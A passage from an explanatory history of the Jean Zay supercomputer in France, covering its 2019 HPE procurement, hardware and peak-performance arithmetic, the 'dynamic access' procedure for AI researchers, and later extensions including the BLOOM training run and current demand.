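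Choosing Atos-Bull would have reduced that dependence only a little. Its Joliot-Curie supercomputer used Intel processors throughout, although one of its two sections had a network designed by Atos-Bull. The exascale programme was a more ambitious attempt to use European technology. In June 2018 GENCI expected one of two European exascale machines to use European components, and it was taking part in a project with Atos-Bull, the CEA and the French chip company Kalray to develop a European processor. Jean Zay was due within a year, too soon to use that technology. Even its 2024 extension, which GENCI bought from Eviden, runs on Nvidia GPUs.

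## What was built and how AI researchers got access

HPE installed Jean Zay at Orsay in the summer of 2019. The CNRS put the price at €25 million. The €13 million that apparently came from the AI plan and Facebook would have covered about half. The CNRS also said that GENCI had opened the competitive dialogue, with five candidates, in November 2017. This was four months before the Villani report, so GENCI must have fitted the AI requirements into a procedure it had begun as an ordinary replacement.

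In July GENCI opened the machine to a few large test projects, which it calls *grands challenges*. It has started every new supercomputer this way since 2008, according to its *Rapport d'activités* for 2025. A few teams receive a very large share of the machine and accept that it may be unstable, while the engineers learn how it behaves under load. Denis Veynante, who was responsible for computing and data at the CNRS, explained that a buyer cannot test a supercomputer beforehand, so the manufacturer commits by contract to a performance it has not yet demonstrated. HPE also lent specialised engineers for a year to help users prepare their programs. Normal service began in October 2019, and the machine was officially inaugurated in January 2020.

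### The hardware

Jean Zay was an HPE SGI 8600, a model built for high-performance computing. Lavocat and colleagues listed 1,528 servers, or nodes, with two Intel CPUs each and no GPUs, and 261 nodes with two Intel CPUs and four Nvidia V100 GPUs each, for a total of 1,044 GPUs.

The CPU-only nodes had 61,120 cores and 4.8 gigabytes of memory per core. Their memory per core was far higher than Turing's and comparable to Ada's, so the nodes could take over work from both.

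All the nodes shared Intel's Omni-Path network. A CPU-only node had one link of 100 gigabits per second, and a GPU node had four. Training a neural network on several nodes requires this capacity because the GPUs must combine their corrections to the network after each batch of examples.

The machine had one petabyte (a million gigabytes) of flash storage, which could deliver 300 gigabytes per second, and 30 petabytes of ordinary disk storage, which could deliver 150. Fast storage is important in AI because training programs read the same examples many times, often from millions of small files. IDRIS also kept 25 AI datasets on the machine, about 10 million files in total, so teams did not each have to bring their own copy.

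Water carried away about 90 per cent of Jean Zay's heat, and air the rest. IDRIS had used water cooling before, but had to chill the water to 12°C. Jean Zay took in water at 32°C and returned it at 42°C, and cooling it back to 32°C required much less energy. According to the CNRS, the research ministry made a special investment in this system, and the waste heat warmed the computing centre and neighbouring buildings.

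### The peak figure

GENCI usually gave the machine's peak speed as 14 petaflop/s, while CNRS Images gave it more exactly as 13.9. The chips' specifications lead to the same result. A V100 has 2,560 units for 64-bit arithmetic, and each can perform one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. At 1.53 billion cycles per second, that makes 7.8 teraflop/s. The Intel CPU, a Xeon Gold 6248, has 20 cores that can each perform 32 operations per cycle at 2.5 billion cycles per second, for a total of 1.6 teraflop/s.

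| Type of node | Nodes | CPUs | GPUs | Peak from CPUs (petaflop/s) | Peak from GPUs (petaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU-only | 1,528 | 3,056 | 0 | 4.9 | 0 |
| With GPUs | 261 | 522 | 1,044 | 0.8 | 8.1 |
| Total | 1,789 | 3,578 | 1,044 | 5.7 | 8.1 |

The unrounded total peak is 13.87 petaflop/s. GPU nodes made up 15 per cent of the nodes but supplied 65 per cent of the peak, including 59 per cent from the GPUs alone. The CPU-only section was still more than three times as fast as Ada and Turing together, so simulation teams that never used a GPU also gained a great deal.

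The machine's total speed was much higher for AI because the V100 contains Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small tables of 16-bit numbers and add up the results at 32 bits. The Next Platform, a trade publication, gave their speed as 125 teraflop/s per GPU, sixteen times the 64-bit figure. It put the total for the whole machine at about 130 petaflop/s. It counted only five supercomputers with more V100s. Of those, the largest was Summit in the United States, which had 27,648.

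Summit's history also helps explain why GENCI could combine simulation and AI in one purchase. According to The Next Platform, Summit's buyers had not planned a machine for AI. Nvidia added the Tensor Cores to its design after the purchase had begun, which made Summit a very powerful AI computer. Villani's team had insisted that AI machines and traditional supercomputers have notably different architectures. That difference mattered much less with a chip that was fast at both 64-bit simulation and low-precision training.

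### How much of the machine was for AI

HPE, like the government, was inconsistent about how far the machine was dedicated to AI. In its description in insideHPC's *France to Double Supercomputing Capacity with Jean Zay Ai System from HPE*, the company promised France's leading centre for AI, but the research subjects it listed began with particle physics and cosmology, followed by fusion energy and climate forecasting.

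GENCI's figures suggest that half of Jean Zay's original 1,044 GPUs were for AI. *Les infrastructures pour le déploiement de l’IA en France et en Europe* (Proux, 2020) gives the number of GPUs for AI as 770, after an extension early that year had added 248. That leaves 522 before the extension, exactly half of 1,044. Proux also said that the extension had increased GPU resources by 48 per cent, which fits an increase from 522 but not from 1,044.

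GENCI seems to have initially set aside half the GPUs for AI and left the other half, along with all the CPU-only nodes, to its traditional users. AI's half of the GPU nodes provided about a third of the machine's computing power, measured at 64-bit precision. GENCI could move GPU nodes between the two groups as demand changed.

### Dynamic access

In a booklet on the first test projects, IDRIS (2020) wrote that AI researchers worked differently from traditional HPC users and were not used to the constraints of a national centre. GENCI therefore followed Allistène's advice and created a separate procedure for them, called dynamic access. LaLIST, a CNRS information service, published a notice about it on 20 September 2019, shortly before normal service began.

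At first the procedure covered only Jean Zay, and only researchers developing AI algorithms, methods or tools could use it. Researchers applying existing AI methods in another science had to use the older procedures. Doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and master's students on research placements could lead a project, whereas regular access required the leader to be a permanent member of staff. Companies could also apply, on the usual condition that they published their results.

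Applicants first opened an account on a national website, which could take from a few days to several weeks. They could then submit a short application at any time of year, and the head of the computing centre checked it within a few days. If the request exceeded 10,000 GPU-hours or a tenth of the AI section, an expert from GENCI's AI committee also had to approve it.

| | Regular access | Preparatory access | Dynamic access |
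|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Large production runs | Testing and adapting programs | Developing AI algorithms |
| Applications | Twice a year | All year | All year |
| Duration | One year | Six months | One year |
| Committee review | Yes | No | No |
| Average allocation | 5 million core-hours | 50,000 core-hours | 10,000 GPU-hours |

An allocation of 10,000 GPU-hours can keep one four-GPU node busy for 104 days, or 48 GPUs busy for almost nine days. Proux noted that dynamic projects did not have to use their hours at a steady pace, which suited researchers who tested ideas on a small scale and then needed many GPUs at once.

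At 64-bit peak speed, the average regular allocation of 5 million core-hours on Jean Zay's CPUs equals about 51,000 GPU-hours, five times the average dynamic allocation. But at the lower precision used for AI, the 10,000 GPU-hours of a dynamic allocation provide about three times as many operations as those 5 million core-hours. A doctoral student could thus obtain substantial computing for AI without a scientific committee reviewing the project.

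GENIAL had proposed going further than dynamic access, which still required an application and a check, by letting researchers use part of the machine without prior approval. IDRIS justified the remaining rules by the value and strategic importance of the equipment, and expected all other users to benefit from the greater flexibility soon.

### The first year

It was uncertain whether AI researchers would use Jean Zay. Raphaël Godoffe, who managed HPE's bid, told the CNRS that his company had needed to show these researchers what a supercomputer offered compared with the machines in their own laboratories.

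By 1 June 2020, after eight months of normal service, GENCI had opened 257 dynamic projects, of which about 70 were active in any month. According to Proux, their monthly demand reached 700,000 GPU-hours. The 770 GPUs for AI could supply at most about 554,000 in a 30-day month. Use peaked in February and May, just before the paper deadlines for the large international conferences.

Requena (2020) put the number of dynamic projects after a full year at 350 in one place and about 400 in another. By then, the machine had as many AI projects as HPC projects. The two groups used about the same number of GPU hours, but HPC used far more CPU hours. Requena still listed renewing the equipment of Ada and Turing among the machine's objectives, alongside its role in the AI plan.

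Most of the AI work concerned images or language, and projects used between 4 and 48 GPUs on average. Villani's team had predicted that the great majority of projects would need only dozens of GPUs, and part of a shared machine was enough for work on this scale. The figures cannot show how many teams would have run larger jobs if they had been given larger allocations.

AI researchers also needed different help, so IDRIS installed the main programming tools for neural networks, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. In 2020 it had four engineers for AI and ten for HPC. By November 2021, nine of the 21 people on its support team were AI specialists, according to GENCI's *A new partition dedicated to AI for the Jean Zay supercomputer* (2021).

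AI and HPC researchers continued to use the machine differently. Medeiros (2023) reported in *Jean Zay* that AI accounted for 70 per cent of the 1,450 projects but only 40 per cent of the 2,700 users. That works out at roughly one user per AI project and almost four per HPC project. Project counts, which GENCI and the CNRS often cite, therefore make AI's share of users look larger than it was.

### The extensions and BLOOM

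GENCI enlarged Jean Zay four times in its first five years. In early 2020, 248 additional GPUs brought the peak to about 16 petaflop/s. Facebook's gift may have helped pay for them. Another 1,404 V100s raised the total to 28 petaflop/s that summer, a year earlier than GENCI had planned.

The third extension, which GENCI planned for January 2022, consisted of 52 servers with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs each. GENCI described them as particularly suitable for large language and vision models, and named BigScience as an example of a project it hoped to support. For more than three months between March and July 2022, BigScience, an international collaboration led by the company Hugging Face, used 384 of the 416 new GPUs to train BLOOM, an openly available language model with 176 billion parameters that can write in 46 human languages. The training took about a million GPU-hours, a hundred times the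 average dynamic allocation of 2020.

Macron announced the fourth extension in June 2023 to help develop generative AI in France. Eviden supplied 1,456 Nvidia H100 GPUs, which raised the machine's peak performance from 36.85 to 125.9 petaflop/s. The CNRS calculated that the machine became about 3.5 times as fast at 64-bit precision and 13 times as fast at the lower precision that AI uses. According to GENCI's *New milestone for the French AI flagship, Jean Zay* (2024), the new section entered normal service in early October 2024. It was officially inaugurated on 13 May 2025.

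These purchases reduced the share of the machine's computing power that came from CPU-only nodes. In 2019 those nodes supplied 35 per cent of the 64-bit peak. By 2025 IDRIS had kept only 720 of the 1,528, and they supplied 2 per cent. Simulation teams use the GPUs too, but in 2025 GENCI allotted 80 per cent of the GPU-hours on its machines to projects that used AI methods.

### Demand and access today

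The number of AI projects selected each year rose from 72 in 2019 to more than 1,400 in 2024, according to the CNRS. GENCI counted 1,693 in 2025, although that figure includes projects on Adastra, the newer machine at Montpellier. GENCI also reported that 2025 was the first year it allotted more computing time to AI as a tool for other sciences than to research on AI itself. Yet by its own figures, about three quarters of the GPU-hours for AI went through the committee for AI research. These statements can both be true only if that committee also handled many projects applying AI to other sciences.

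According to GENCI's report for 2025, requests for Jean Zay had reached nearly five times its capacity. In the same report, Pierre-François Lavallée, the director of IDRIS, put demand for the newest section at two to three times what was available. Requests may overstate the need, however. GENCI's AI committee allotted 74 million GPU-hours in 2025, counted in V100 equivalents, and its projects used 36 million. Part of the difference may arise because allocations that start late in the year run into the next one.

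GENCI has kept dynamic access and raised its limit to 50,000 GPU-hours a year. The procedure has also spread beyond AI, as IDRIS expected in 2020. About a hundred projects in quantum chemistry and molecular modelling used it in 2025. For the largest jobs, GENCI has begun testing "strategic allocations", which provide several hundred thousand GPU-hours within two or three months. It chose six projects for the trial, including one in which the software company Linagora and its partners trained language models.

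Companies led 12 per cent of the AI projects on GENCI's GPUs in 2025 and used 21 per cent of the hours. Villani's team had intended a smaller role for them, with access only through joint projects with the 3IA institutes.

The parts of Jean Zay installed in 2019 are now due for replacement themselves. GENCI's report describes the budget for this as very uncertain.
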